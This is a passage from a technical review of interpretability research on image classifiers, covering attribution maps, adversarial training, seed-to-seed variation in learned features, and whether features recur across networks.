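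One loss was cross-entropy, the usual choice, which turns the scores *s* into probabilities that sum to one, e^*s*/Σe^*s*, and penalizes a low probability for the correct category. The other was binary cross-entropy, which treats each category as a separate yes-or-no question. To test the maps, they arranged photographs from nine categories in a 3-by-3 grid, asked an attribution method to explain the score for each category, and measured how much of the positive attribution fell on the right photograph. A map that spread its attribution evenly would get 11%. These are the results for ordinary ResNet-50s that they had trained with labels:

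| Attribution method | How it works | Cross-entropy | Binary cross-entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer-wise relevance propagation | Divides the score among units, layer by layer, back to the pixels | 9% | 32% |
| Integrated gradients | Averages derivatives on the way from a baseline image to the photograph | 14% | 28% |
| Input × gradient | Multiplies each pixel by its derivative | 10% | 18% |
| Grad-CAM | Combines the last convolutional layer's channels according to their derivatives | 16% | 42% |

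The two versions had nearly the same accuracy, 75.5% and 75.6%. With cross-entropy, two of the four methods did worse than an even spread.

The effect was often larger in networks whose earlier layers had learned without labels. In one trained with DINO, the score for layer-wise relevance propagation rose from 52% to 92%. But Grad-CAM and input × gradient did not improve consistently in these networks, so the benefit depends partly on the attribution method. Gairola and colleagues conclude that the training of the last layer matters more for attribution maps than the training of the rest of the network.

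They trace the problem to cross-entropy, which doesn't change when the same number is added to all the scores. The addition multiplies the top and bottom of e^*s*/Σe^*s* by the same factor, so the probabilities stay the same. For example, a last layer might use just two features, wheels and grass, with weights of (2, 0) for "car" and (0, 1) for "cow". In a photograph where both features have a value of 1, the scores are 2 and 1, and wheels account for all of the car score. Adding (0, 3) to both sets of weights changes the scores to 5 and 4. The probabilities are the same as before, but grass now accounts for three-fifths of the car score, so an attribution map for "car" would highlight the grass.

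Gairola and colleagues built two such last layers for a real network. Both gave identical predictions for every image, but layer-wise relevance propagation put 65.7% of the attribution in the right place for one and 11.9% for the other. Binary cross-entropy doesn't let all the scores shift together freely, because adding 3 to every score would produce "yes" predictions where the answer is no.

This problem should be small in torchvision's own networks. Cross-entropy's updates to the 1,000 sets of last-layer weights cancel out, so they never change the sets' average. Weight decay, which PyTorch's developers used for both V1 and V2, steadily shrinks that average towards zero. Anyone can check this by averaging the 1,000 sets in each file. Comparisons between torchvision and timm are more likely to cause problems. V1 and V2 both use cross-entropy, whereas Gairola and colleagues cite the timm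 recipes as an example of training with binary cross-entropy. Their result suggests that attribution maps from timm's ResNet-50 could look better localized than torchvision's even if the earlier layers were much alike.

### Adversarial training

Adversarial training changes the whole network by training it on altered images. At each step, the program looks for the small pixel changes, within a limit ε, that raise the error most, and trains on the result. It is meant to make the network harder to fool, but it also makes the network's gradient maps look cleaner. *On the Connection Between Adversarial Robustness and Saliency Map Interpretability* (2019) found that the maps of more robust networks resemble the photograph more closely.

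Lunk, Garreau and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining the Saliency Map Sparsity of Adversarially-Trained Neural Networks*, measured this on a set of ResNet-50s that Salman and colleagues had trained on ImageNet with different limits. Networks trained with higher limits had sparser gradients, meaning that fewer pixels accounted for most of the gradient. Five retrained copies of a smaller network, tested on small photographs, gave almost the same averages, so the random seed does not explain the trend.

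A network with a single layer shows why this happens. Suppose the score is the sum of each pixel times a weight *w*. If an attacker may change every pixel by up to ε, the worst attack moves each pixel by ε in the harmful direction and changes the score by ε(|*w*₁| + |*w*₂| + …). Training against this attack penalizes the sum of the absolute weights, so shrinking a weight from 0.01 to 0 reduces the penalty as much as shrinking one from 1.01 to 1. Many small weights therefore end up at zero. If the limit instead applies to the overall length of the change, the penalty is ε√(*w*₁² + *w*₂² + …), and removing small weights barely reduces it. In experiments, Lunk and colleagues found that training against this second kind of attack did not make the gradients sparser. They prove a version of the argument for networks with two layers, two categories and a slightly modified form of adversarial training,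 so the support for applying it to ResNet-50 comes from the measurements, not the proof.

Adversarial training shrinks the whole gradient, which by itself raises the share of derivatives below a fixed threshold. But Lunk and colleagues found the same trend with Hoyer sparsity, which doesn't change when all the derivatives shrink by the same factor.

Sparser maps aren't necessarily easier to understand. *Optimism in the Face of Adversity* (2020) cautions that claims about robust networks matching human vision rest mostly on looking at pictures. In *Improving Interpretability in Medical Imaging Diagnosis using Adversarial Training* (2020), one setting gave fairly clear maps for three images and a noisy one for a fourth, and maps differed between runs with different seeds. A paper that studies a "robust ResNet-50" should therefore state the kind of attack and the perturbation limit as well as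 the weights.

### Mixup, CutMix and the two torchvision networks

Mixup and CutMix, both part of the V2 recipe, also affect explanations when tested separately. *SaliencyMix* (2020) compares class activation maps, a forerunner of Grad-CAM, from ResNet-50s trained with different augmentations. On images that combined two objects, the network trained with CutMix located both, while the one trained with mixup had trouble telling them apart. The evidence is a handful of pictures, and the pasted-together images resemble CutMix's training data.

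*FMix* (2020) reports a measure of how much early features contribute to a network's output. Networks scored 146 with ordinary training, 162 with mixup and 131 with CutMix. These differences are much larger than the margins of 3 to 6 points across repeated runs. V2's recipe includes both methods, which moved the score in opposite directions, so these results can't predict how V2 differs from V1.

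There seems to be no published comparison of attribution maps from V1 and V2. *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (2025) comes closest, comparing what individual units respond to. SemanticLens collects images that strongly activate a unit and converts them into a vector with Mobile-CLIP, a model that gives similar vectors to images and descriptions with similar meanings. Researchers can then compare units from different networks without matching them by number. The paper compares a standard ResNet-50 with a more extensively trained one labelled ResNet50v2. These are evidently torchvision's two sets of weights.

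V1 and V2 share many concepts, such as birds, but V2, the better-trained network, has more specific ones, including the fur textures of particular dogs. For example, V1 uses a mop-like concept to recognize both mops and Komondors, a breed with a white, corded coat, while V2 has a concept specific to Komondors. If a researcher traced the "Komondor" score in V1 and found a mop detector, the finding would be correct for V1 but not for V2. SemanticLens's developers link the difference to longer training, but V1 and V2 differ in a dozen other ways, any of which might be responsible.

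*Diagnosing Generalization Failures from Representational Geometry Markers* (2026) compares older and newer torchvision weights for 20 architectures, using the activations just before the classification layer. The activations for a category often spread in more directions with the older weights. Both networks received photographs resized the same way, so preprocessing doesn't explain the difference. *Can Biases in ImageNet Models Explain Generalization?* (2024) includes V2 and several timm recipes in a larger set of ResNet-50s, and measures biases in how the networks behave, not in how an attribution method explains them.

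### Fragile methods and real differences

When V1 and V2 produce different maps for the same photograph, the attribution method may be unreliable, or the networks may use different parts of the picture, in which case the maps should differ. In Gairola and colleagues' experiment, the maps differed even though the predictions were identical, which is a clear case of an unreliable method, at least for explaining predictions. The adversarially trained networks are a clear case of a real difference between networks. A gradient map is a list of derivatives, and if the derivatives differ, the networks respond differently to small changes in the pixels. Most comparisons fall between these two cases.

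A simple first check is to alter a network in a way that can't affect its predictions and see whether the maps change. A researcher could add the same set of numbers to all 1,000 sets of last-layer weights in V1, which shifts every category's score for an image by the same amount. If the maps change, the method needs fixing before it is used to compare V1 with V2. One fix is to explain the difference between a category's score and the average of all the scores, because the shift then cancels out.

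An attribution method can also be too stable. If its maps hardly change when a network loses what it learned, similar maps from V1 and V2 don't show whether the two networks work alike. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) checks for this in five attribution methods by comparing their maps for a pretrained ResNet-50 before and after randomizing its weights.

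To test whether the maps reflect a real difference between the networks, the researcher has to alter the photographs. In each one, cropped the same way for both networks, the researcher would mark region A, which ranks high only in V1's map, and region B, of the same size, which ranks high only in V2's. The researcher would then cover each region in turn and record how far each network's score for the correct class falls. If the difference is real, covering A should lower V1's score more than covering B does, and covering B should lower V2's score more. If covering A lowers both networks' scores more, they rely on the same region and V2's map is misleading. If covering A and covering B lower the scores equally in both networks, the difference between the maps is probably noise.

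V2's training could distort this test. Random erasing and CutMix removed rectangles from V2's training images but not from V1's, so covering any part of an image may reduce V1's accuracy more. Comparing A with B within each network removes most of this advantage, and the researcher could repeat the test with blurred patches instead of blank ones. Even a clear result would not show that the recipe caused the difference, because V1 and V2 are single runs. To show that, the researcher would need several networks trained with each recipe, to see whether maps differ more between recipes than between seeds.

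## The same network retrained from different random seeds

To separate the effect of a training recipe from chance, researchers need to know how much two networks differ when only the seed changes. Several groups have measured this by training one architecture repeatedly with the same recipe. Their results depend heavily on what they compare, because two layers can hold much the same information but have few matching units.

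### Matching units in four AlexNets

Li, Yosinski and colleagues (2015), in *Convergent Learning*, trained four AlexNets in Caffe on the 2012 ImageNet images, each from different random initial weights. They used CaffeNet's order of pooling and normalization. They also connected every unit to all the channels in the previous layer, whereas the Toronto group had split the original AlexNet across two graphics processors and omitted some of these connections. The four networks had top-1 accuracies between 58.65% and 58.84%, so accuracy is no reason to prefer one over another.

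Li and colleagues then ran the networks on the validation images and looked for units that respond to the same things. For a unit with activation *X* in one network and a unit with activation *Y* in the same layer of another, they calculated the correlation

*r* = E[(*X* − μ_X)(*Y* − μ_Y)] / (σ_X σ_Y)

where E is the average over all images and positions, μ is a unit's mean activation and σ is its standard deviation. The correlation is 1 if the two activations rise and fall together in a straight-line relationship and 0 if there is no such relationship. It doesn't change if one unit's activations are all twice as large.

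They paired the units in two ways. In the first, each unit in network 1 gets the most similar unit in network 2, even if that unit already has a partner. In the second, every unit gets its own partner, and an algorithm picks the set of pairs with the highest total correlation. The two methods agreed for most units with a good match. In the first layer, the best pairs had correlations near 1 and the worst had correlations near 0.3.

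The table gives the share of units in network 1 that have no partner in network 2 with a correlation above 0.5. The last three columns come from a second experiment, in which Li and colleagues predicted each unit from several units in the other network.

| Convolutional layer | Units | No partner above 0.5 | Prediction error, no penalty | Lowest error with a penalty | Error with the strongest penalty |
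|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96 | 17% | 0.170 | 0.162 | 0.517 |
| 2 | 256 | 37% | 0.372 | 0.337 | 0.514 |
| 3 | 384 | 63% | 0.434 | 0.383 | 0.496 |
| 4 | 384 | 92% | 0.478 | 0.423 | 0.488 |
| 5 | 256 | 75% | 0.484 | 0.436 | 0.477 |

A correlation of 0.5 is a lenient standard, since two units that just meet it share only a quarter (0.5²) of their variation. Even so, only about 30 of the 384 units in the fourth layer meet it. These results come from one pair of networks, so they don't show how much the number varies from pair to pair.

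Correlation can miss relationships that don't follow a straight line. Li and colleagues therefore repeated the matching with mutual information, which measures how much knowing one unit's activation tells you about the other's:

*I*(*X*; *Y*) = Σ *p*(*a*, *b*) log[*p*(*a*, *b*) / (*p*(*a*) *p*(*b*))]

Here *p*(*a*, *b*) is how often the two units have activations *a* and *b* at the same time, and *p*(*a*) and *p*(*b*) are how often each value occurs overall. If the units are unrelated, *p*(*a*, *b*) equals *p*(*a*) *p*(*b*) and the sum is zero. Seven of the eight best pairs in the first layer stayed the same, so the choice of measure seems to matter little there.

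The results suggest that findings about single units in later layers may not carry over to a retrained network. The face detector that Yosinski and colleagues described, channel 151, is in the fifth convolutional layer of a network with nearly the same design as the one Li and colleagues studied. If that layer behaves like the one Li and colleagues measured, a retrained copy has perhaps a one in four chance of containing a single unit that even loosely matches a given channel. A face detector could be more likely than the average unit to have a match, but that can't be determined from one network.

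### Predicting a unit from several others

A unit may also lack a partner because the other network divides the same information differently. Li and colleagues give the example of one network that represents human faces with six units and another that uses five. At least one of the six will then have no good partner, even though both networks encode the same information about faces.

To allow for this, they trained a mapping that predicts each unit in one network from a weighted sum of the units in the same layer of the other. Training minimized the squared prediction error plus λΣ|*w*|, a penalty on the absolute values of the mapping's weights. This penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero, so each prediction uses only a few units, and fewer still when λ is larger.

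In the first layer, a mapping that used an average of 4.7 units per prediction had an error of 0.235, compared with 0.170 for one that could use all 96. In the second layer, a mapping that used an average of 2.5 units per prediction did nearly as well as one that could use all 256. The first two layers of the networks therefore seem to contain many of the same small groups of features, even where the individual units differ.

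The third, fourth and fifth layers gave poor predictions even without a penalty. The strongest penalty presumably removes almost every connection, so the last column of the table shows roughly the error of a mapping that predicts nothing. In the fifth layer, the best mapping reduced this error only from 0.477 to 0.436.

Li and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the later layers did so badly, but the mapping may be part of the reason. A moderate penalty lowered the prediction error in every layer. A penalty can't improve how well a fully trained mapping fits its own training images, so the mappings without one had either not finished training or overfitted those images. A better mapping might show that the later layers have more in common.

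In *Towards Understanding Learning Representations*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2018) introduced a more formal way to compare groups of units in two networks. A group in one network matches a group in the other if weighted sums of the units in either group can reproduce every unit in the other group to within a small error ε. The largest match in a layer shows how much the two networks share. They found that convolutional layers trained from different initial weights were less similar by this measure than researchers generally expected.

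*Non-uniqueness phenomenon of object representation in modelling IT cortex* (2019), a paper on whether trained networks can serve as models of the brain, reports that the largest matches in VGG and ResNet contained only a tiny share of each layer's units. It also describes the representations in Li and colleagues' four AlexNets as largely different. Li and colleagues themselves conclude that the networks share a core of features and that each also has some rare features of its own. The first two layers of the AlexNets fit Li and colleagues' description, while the later layers are closer to the 2019 paper's.

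### Counting the units that match a concept

Two networks could have few matching units but still be equally easy to interpret. Bau, Zhou and colleagues (2017) tested this in *Network Dissection* by counting the units that respond to recognizable concepts. The Circuits researchers compared this automatic labelling method with their own families of units.

The method uses a collection of photographs in which people have marked nearly 1,200 concepts, including colours, textures, parts of objects and whole scenes. For each unit, it finds the activation level that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the collection. It then marks the region *M* of each photograph where the unit exceeds this level and compares it with the region *L* that carries a given label. The score is the intersection over union:

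IoU = Σ|*M* ∩ *L*| / Σ|*M* ∪ *L*|

The score is the area where the two regions overlap divided by the area that at least one of them covers, with both areas added up over the photographs. Bau and colleagues call a unit a detector if its best score is above 0.04. This threshold is generous, since two regions of equal size reach it when less than 8% of each lies inside the other. They report that other thresholds changed the number of detectors but not the ranking of the networks.

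Network Dissection (Bau et al., 2017) took an AlexNet that recognizes 205 kinds of scene and trained three more copies from new random weights. All had a top-1 accuracy of about 50.0%. Their last convolutional layers had similar numbers of detectors, which are units that respond to a recognizable concept, and these detectors covered similar numbers of different concepts.

Networks with equal counts may still detect different concepts. One could have a unit for lamps where another has a unit for staircases. Bau and colleagues put the results for each copy on their project page, including those for a fourth copy that the paper doesn't discuss. Anyone could therefore compare the lists of concepts without training a network.

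The researchers also trained one network without dropout and one with batch normalization. The network without dropout had more texture detectors and fewer object detectors, and its accuracy was 49.2%. Batch normalization raised the accuracy to 50.5% but substantially reduced the number of detectors. That network's last place among five runs is weak evidence by itself, because it would happen one time in five even if batch normalization had no effect. The result is convincing only because the drop was large and the ordinary runs were so similar.

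Bau and colleagues replaced the 256 channels of the last convolutional layer with 256 random mixtures of them, chosen so that the next layer could undo the mixing exactly. The network's predictions stayed the same, but the number of different concepts with a detector fell by 80%. They suspect, but did not test directly, that batch normalization makes it easier for a network to drift towards such mixtures during training. If GoogLeNets with batch normalization have fewer clear single-unit detectors than those without it, the difference may therefore not be due to the seed.

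A unit's label can also depend on when the trainers saved the weights, even within a single run. Object detectors began to appear after about 10,000 iterations, or slightly more than one pass through the scene photographs. The standard run lasted 300,000 iterations, and Bau and colleagues continued it to 2.4 million. The extended version of the paper, *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017), follows individual units through training. Unit 138 already responded to snowy mountains at iteration 2,446. Units 74 and 108 detected roads at first, and later detected cars and airplanes.

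### Comparing distances between images

Mehrer, Spoerer and colleagues (2020), in *Individual differences among deep neural network models*, compared networks using representational similarity analysis, which does not require matching units. This method from neuroscience tests whether two networks represent the same images as similar.

For each layer, they recorded the activations for 1,000 test images, 100 from each of 10 categories. They then calculated the distance between every pair of images as 1 − *r*, where *r* is the correlation between the layer's activations for the two images. This gives 1,000 × 999 / 2 = 499,500 distances for each network. If *d*₁ and *d*₂ are the lists of distances from two networks, their representational consistency is

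consistency = [corr(*d*₁, *d*₂)]²

A consistency of 44% means that one network's distances account for 44% of the variation in the other's. Renumbering the units doesn't change the distances, and mixing the units as Bau and colleagues did barely changes them. The measure therefore can't detect a loss of interpretable units, but it can show whether networks differ in more than how they divide information among units.

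Mehrer and colleagues trained ten copies each of two small networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten categories. They also trained ten AlexNets on ImageNet. Within each group, only the seed differed, which gave 45 pairs of networks to compare:

| Network | Training images | Lowest average consistency |
|---|---|---|
| All-CNN-C | CIFAR-10 | 44% |
| All-CNN-7 | CIFAR-10 | 71% |
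| AlexNet | ImageNet | 62% |

All three groups were highly consistent in the first layer and less so in later ones. In AlexNet, consistency was lowest in the first fully connected layer and rose to 84% in the layer before the output. For the small networks, changing the seed reduced consistency about as much as training on entirely different photographs of the same categories.

Most of the inconsistency was in the distances between images of the same category. When Mehrer and colleagues averaged the activations for each category and compared only the distances between the ten averages, the consistency in All-CNN-C's last layer rose from 44% to 88%. Averages of randomly chosen images were less consistent, so averaging alone doesn't explain the improvement. Two of these networks might both represent cats as closer to dogs than to trucks, but differ in which photographs of cats they represent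 as most alike.

Mehrer and colleagues think networks trained from different seeds differ because training rewards separating the categories but does little to constrain how images are arranged within each one. The layers that separated categories best were the least consistent across seeds (*r* = −0.92), but this is limited evidence for their explanation because both properties change with depth and might do so for unrelated reasons. Dropout made the networks more consistent but did not remove the differences. The networks became less alike as their accuracy improved during training.

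The consistency figures have narrow margins of error, such as 43% to 46% for All-CNN-C. But each network appears in nine of the 45 pairs, so the pairs are not independent. If the calculation assumed independence, the true margins are wider, though the gap between 44% and 88% is far too large for wider margins to explain.

### Comparing concepts

Kondapaneni, Mac Aodha and Perona (2025), in *Representational Similarity via Interpretable Visual Concepts*, compared networks by the visual concepts they use. For each category, they cut photographs into patches and put a layer's activations in a table *A*, with one row per patch and one column per unit. They approximated this table as

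*A* ≈ *UW*

where each of the ten rows of *W* is a concept, meaning a pattern of activity across the units, and *U* gives the strength of each concept in each patch. They then predicted *U* for one network from a weighted sum of the units in the other, with the same kind of penalty that Li and colleagues used. The similarity score for a concept is the correlation between its predicted and actual strengths.

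Kondapaneni and colleagues applied this to two vision transformers, which cut an image into patches, represent each patch by a list of numbers called a token, and repeatedly exchange information between the tokens. One was first trained with DINO, which teaches a network to give similar outputs for altered versions of the same photograph. The other was first trained with MAE, which teaches a network to fill in hidden parts of a photograph. They fine-tuned both to recognize bird species, using two seeds.

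The average similarity was 0.89 between the two DINO networks and 0.80 between a DINO and an MAE network, whichever of the two seeds they used. The seed therefore mattered less than the method of pretraining. However, both DINO networks started from the same pretrained weights, so the seed affected only the fine-tuning. Two networks pretrained separately with DINO could well have a similarity below 0.89. The 0.89 figure also comes from a single pair of networks.

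Their experiment with ResNet-18, a smaller relative of ResNet-50, is closer to a full test because they trained two networks from scratch on the bird photographs. The concepts in the last layer were again highly similar. Leaving out 169 kinds of waterbird during training made the networks slightly less similar, and adding photographs of cars made a much larger difference. But the networks recognized only about 34% of the birds correctly, and two weak networks may be similar for reasons that don't apply to good ones.

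These scores come from a different test than Li and colleagues' results for later layers, which look much worse. Kondapaneni and colleagues predicted ten broad patterns per category, while Li and colleagues predicted every unit at every position in the image, so a network could pass the first test and fail the second.

### Explanation maps that reverse

Changing the seed can also reverse an explanation. Schaffer, Manor and Michaeli (2026), in *The Explainability Illusion*, studied a popular way of making explanation maps for vision transformers. Besides a token for each patch of the image, these networks usually have a class token, which collects information from the whole image. The network's last step turns the class token into category scores. To make a map, researchers apply this step to each patch token instead. They expect the patches that show an elephant to get the highest scores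 for "elephant".

Schaffer and colleagues compared the average score of patches on the object, *S*_obj, with that of patches in the background, *S*_bg. They summarized each network by the share of images for which *S*_obj was larger. They called a network aligned if this share was at least two-thirds, inverted if it was below one-third, and unexplainable if it fell in between.

They then trained many small transformers on artificial images of a small patterned square on a background of noise, using three seeds for every combination of settings. Some learned to classify the square, and others learned to match each image with a related list of numbers, much as CLIP matches photographs with captions. In one combination for the matching task, two seeds produced aligned networks and the third produced an inverted one. In another, the three seeds produced one network of each type. Among the classifiers,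 one seed out of three gave at least partly inverted maps where the others gave aligned ones.

A small example shows why training doesn't prevent networks with the same predictions from giving different maps. Suppose a patch with a dog should add 4 to the "dog" score and a background patch should add 1. One network could store 4 and 1 in the patch tokens and add them to the class token. Another could store −4 and −1 and subtract them. Both get a score of 5, but in the second network the background patch has the higher value, so the map highlights the background. Schaffer and colleagues prove a similar result for a simple one-layer transformer. Different weights can give aligned, inverted or unexplainable maps while the predictions stay the same and are the best possible for the task. The training loss depends only on the predictions, so it is the same whichever kind of map the weights give.

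The reversals are examples that Schaffer and colleagues picked out, so they don't show how often a seed changes the type of map. The networks were also tiny and were never given photographs. But released transformers show the same range of behaviour. Of the 25 classifiers the team tested on photographs, 19 were aligned, two were unexplainable and four were inverted. DeiT-B gave a higher average score to the object in 92.2% of images, while DeiT-S, a smaller network from the same family, did so in only 1.4%. This difference could be due to the seed rather than size, since only one checkpoint of each was tested.

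There is less evidence about the attribution maps that researchers usually make for convolutional networks. Lunk and colleagues' five retrained networks had almost the same average sparsity, but this doesn't show whether they highlighted the same parts of a photograph. In the 2020 medical-imaging study of adversarial training, maps differed between seeds. A direct test would compare the correlation between two seeds' maps for the same photograph with the correlation between their maps for different photographs. The comparison is necessary because objects are often near the centre of a photograph, so even unrelated maps can look alike.

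### Whether the average structure is stable

Someone who studies a released network could accept all this and reply that retraining changes only the details, moving features to other units but leaving the network's overall structure intact. A study of one checkpoint would then still describe the others on average.

Some of the results support this reply. Bau and colleagues found similar numbers of detectors in each copy, and Mehrer and colleagues found that the arrangement of the category averages was largely the same. Li and colleagues report that average activation varies a lot between the units of a network, but the distribution of these averages is nearly identical in all four networks.

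But networks retrained from different seeds differ in more than which unit does what. Mehrer and colleagues' distances don't depend on how the units are numbered, yet for individual images they agreed by as little as 44%. Averaging over many images doesn't guarantee stability either, since Schaffer and colleagues' measure is such an average and still reversed between seeds.

A property may be more likely to stay the same across seeds if the training loss constrains it. Every copy learns from the same categories, which limits how it can arrange them. The loss doesn't constrain the sign of a patch token as long as the rest of the network compensates, and the sign varied. But the loss can't be the whole explanation, because the number of detectors hardly changed between seeds even though the mixing experiment shows that the loss doesn't constrain it. Something about the architecture or the optimizer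 must keep that number stable, so researchers have to measure stability for each kind of finding.

For the Circuits studies, this means that the claim "InceptionV1 has a family of curve detectors" is more likely to hold after retraining than "unit 447 of module 4c detects cars". A claim about exactly which photographs activate a unit most strongly is probably less likely to hold than either, because the arrangement of images within a category varied most in Mehrer and colleagues' networks.

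### How many runs a claim needs

Suppose a feature appears in a share *p* of all the networks that a recipe could produce. If the runs are independent, the probability that all *n* of them contain the feature is *pⁿ*. Any *p* for which this probability is below 5% is hard to reconcile with *n* successes out of *n*. The lowest share that remains plausible at 95% confidence is therefore

*p* = 0.05^(1/*n*)

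| Runs, all with the feature | Lower bound on the feature's frequency |
|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 3 | 37% |
| 4 | 47% |
| 5 | 55% |
| 10 | 74% |
| 25 | 89% |
| 59 | 95% |

A feature found in all four of Li and colleagues' AlexNets could be missing from half of all such networks. To show that a feature appears in more than 95% of runs, a group would need to find it in 59 runs out of 59. At the speed given in Caffe's guide, training CaffeNet 59 times would have taken about 275 days on one K40 GPU.

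If one of ten runs lacks the feature, the lower bound falls from 74% to 61%. Two successes in three runs give a lower bound of 14% and an upper bound of 98%, so Schaffer and colleagues' examples prove that reversals happen but give little information about how common they are.

The calculation assumes that each run has its own random seed, that the group decided in advance what counts as the feature, and that it kept every run. Public checkpoints often don't meet the last condition, because developers tend to release the most accurate network they have. For example, most of the accuracies in PyTorch's account of its V2 recipe come from the best of three runs.

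Releasing the most accurate run can bias estimates of how common a feature is if the feature is related to accuracy. Suppose half of all runs contain a feature, and runs with it always score higher than runs without it. A developer who releases the best of three runs will release a network with the feature unless all three lack it, so 87.5% of released networks will have it. Five released networks would then all contain the feature about half the time, compared with about 3% for five runs chosen at random. When all five did, a researcher who applied the formula would conclude that the feature appears in at least 55% of runs, when the true figure is 50%. In practice the link with accuracy would be weaker and the error smaller, but nobody can correct for it without knowing how many runs the developers discarded.

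Networks that share initial weights, like the seven in Google's winning entry, are not independent either. A common origin can still matter after training on a new task. The extended *Network Dissection* paper fine-tuned an ImageNet-trained AlexNet to recognize scenes, and 139 of the 256 units in the last convolutional layer kept the same concept. In the opposite direction, from scenes to ImageNet, 135 did.

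## Whether features found in one network appear in others

Retraining with a different seed tests whether a finding recurs within the same architecture. The broader universality claim is that similar features and circuits form across different networks and tasks. Olah and colleagues made this claim in 2020 and call it deliberately speculative. They argue that researchers already accept it for the first layer, where networks trained on photographs usually learn Gabor filters, and that it would be natural for later layers to develop the same features and connect them in the same ways.

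If the same features appear in different networks, researchers could catalogue them once, in what Olah and colleagues call a "periodic table of visual features", and look for them in each new network. If most features do not recur, researchers would have to concentrate on a few important networks.

### Curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors

The evidence from 2020 concerns two families of units. One is curve detectors, each of which responds to a curved line or boundary at one orientation. Those in layer mixed3b of InceptionV1 respond to curves with a radius of about 60 pixels, and respond more strongly when the colours on either side differ. Each detects the same curve at a different angle, and together they cover all orientations. Olah and colleagues do not count units that respond to circles, spirals or sharp corners as curve detectors.

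A high-low frequency detector responds where a fine pattern on one side meets a smooth or coarse one on the other. This helps find the edge of an object when the background is out of focus. Olah and colleagues had not expected these units and were confused by them at first, so wishful thinking is less likely to explain why they saw them in other networks.

"Zoom In: An Introduction to Circuits" reports "a couple" of low-level features in AlexNet, InceptionV1, InceptionV3 and residual networks. It also reports them in networks trained on Places365, a collection of scene photographs, and repeatedly in plain convolutional networks trained from scratch on ImageNet. Its pictures show curve detectors and high-low frequency detectors in AlexNet, InceptionV1, VGG19 and a 50-layer ResNetV2. These are examples, so they don't show whether each network has detectors for every orientation. Olah and colleagues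 call their evidence "anecdotal" and say they had not compared networks enough to give confident answers. They suspect that similar features do form across networks, but leave open whether low-level features are the exception or the rule.

### Checking a curve circuit in another network

Olah and colleagues give seven arguments that the units in InceptionV1 really detect curves. Four concern the units' responses:

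- Images optimized for the units show curves.
- Photographs that activate them strongly contain curves at the expected angle.
- Drawn curves activate them, while straight lines and sharp corners do not do so strongly.
- When a photograph is rotated, one detector's response fades as the next one's grows.

The other three concern the weights. The weights into the units amount to a method for detecting curves, later units use these units to detect shapes such as circles and spirals, and hand-set weights that follow the same method reproduce much of the original units' behaviour.

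In the circuit, 5-by-5 grids of weights connect simpler curve detectors in one layer to the full detectors in the next. If two connected detectors respond most strongly to the same orientation, the positive weights in the grid lie along a curve, so the later detector responds when the earlier one detects a short piece of the curve at each of those points. If the two respond most strongly to opposite orientations, the weights along the curve are negative. The whole pattern rotates with the orientation the detectors respond to most strongly.

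A group can test whether a curve circuit described in one network also appears in another. The group would show the second network drawn curves at many angles and record the angle each unit prefers in two successive layers. It would then check whether the weights are positive between units with similar angles and negative between units with opposite angles, as predicted. Repeating the check with the angles shuffled among the earlier units would show how well the prediction does by chance. Finally, the group could set the predicted weights to zero. If the circuit works as described, the later units should then respond much less to curves.

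A circuit's weights may look different in another network even if it does the same thing. VGG and ResNet-50 mostly use 3-by-3 kernels, which are too small to hold the 5-by-5 pattern, so they would have to build the curve over at least two layers. To see it, the group would have to multiply those layers' weights together, a shortcut that Voss and colleagues found can mislead. Torchvision's googlenet raises the same problem, because curve detectors in mixed3b are concentrated in the branch where it uses a 3-by-3 kernel instead of a 5-by-5 one.

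### Matching units by their activations

Dravid, Gandelsman and colleagues (2023), in *Rosetta Neurons*, searched eight kinds of network for shared units, without deciding beforehand what the units should detect. Five take an image as input: an ordinary ResNet-50 classifier, a ResNet-50 trained with CLIP, a ResNet-50 and a transformer both trained with DINO, and a transformer trained with MAE. The other three are generators, which turn random numbers into images.

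In one study, researchers made 1,600 images with a generator and passed them through the other networks. They calculated the correlation between the activations of each generator unit and each unit in the other networks, over all images and positions. They kept a pair if each unit was among the other's five nearest matches. A generator unit counted as shared if it had a match in every other network, and the researchers grouped shared units that responded alike. This typically gave around 50 concepts, including edges, colours and parts of objects.

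The method has two weaknesses. It sets no minimum correlation, and the two most similar units in any pair of networks are always each other's nearest match, so it will find at least one match even between unrelated networks. It also compares the classifiers only through the generator. If two units each have a correlation of 0.6 with the same generator unit, their correlation with each other could be anywhere from −0.28 to 1.

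Dravid, Bahri and colleagues (2026) addressed the first weakness in a follow-up, *Neuron Populations Exhibit Divergent Selectivity with Scale*. They compared transformers of many sizes using a stricter rule, which requires each unit to be the other's single nearest match. Untrained networks had few matches. When the team shuffled one trained network's activations so that they no longer lined up with the same parts of the same images, only about 20 to 100 matches remained. The number of matches grew steadily with network size in the trained networks, but not in either control.

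In the vision networks, which had from 40,000 to 600,000 units, the number of shared units grew roughly as the total number of units raised to a power between 0.5 and 0.7. With a power of 0.6, a network with 15 times as many units has about five times as many shared units, so the shared fraction is about a third as large.

Dravid and colleagues explain this with a model in which features compete for units. They rank the features by importance and assume that the importance of feature *r* is proportional to *r*^(−β), with β greater than 1. If *s_r* measures how cleanly a single unit captures feature *r*, a network with *N* units maximizes

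Σ *r*^(−β) log(1 + *s_r*), subject to Σ *s_r* ≤ κ*N*

where κ is a constant. At the best allocation, a little more clarity is worth the same for every feature that gets any, so *r*^(−β)/(1 + *s_r*) is the same for all of them. This gives

*s_r* = (*r*₀/*r*)^β − 1

for features ranked above a cutoff *r*₀, and zero for the rest. The limit on the total then makes *r*₀ grow in proportion to *N*^(1/β), which is slower than *N*. A power of 0.6 corresponds to β of about 1.7. In this model, the most important features get units largely to themselves, and these match between networks. The other units contain mixtures that differ from network to network.

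The model fits the trend, but Dravid and colleagues have not derived it from how training works. It also assumes that the networks learn from similar data. The DINOv3 family of networks did not follow the trend. Its training pushes intermediate layers to keep some of the statistics they had earlier in the run, and the team suspects that this changes how features are divided among units.

They also used GPT-5.4, a language model that accepts images, to check whether each unit's 20 most activating images had a single visual feature in common. In larger networks, more of the shared units and fewer of the others passed this check. GPT-5.4 makes mistakes in such judgments. In a separate test, it was right about 79% of the time when picking out which of ten new images would activate a unit, compared with 50% for guessing.

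### Features spread over several units

If most units mix several features, searching unit by unit will miss features that two networks share. Olah and colleagues call this mixing superposition. In InceptionV1, for example, the car detector in module 4c feeds several units in the next module that mainly detect dogs.

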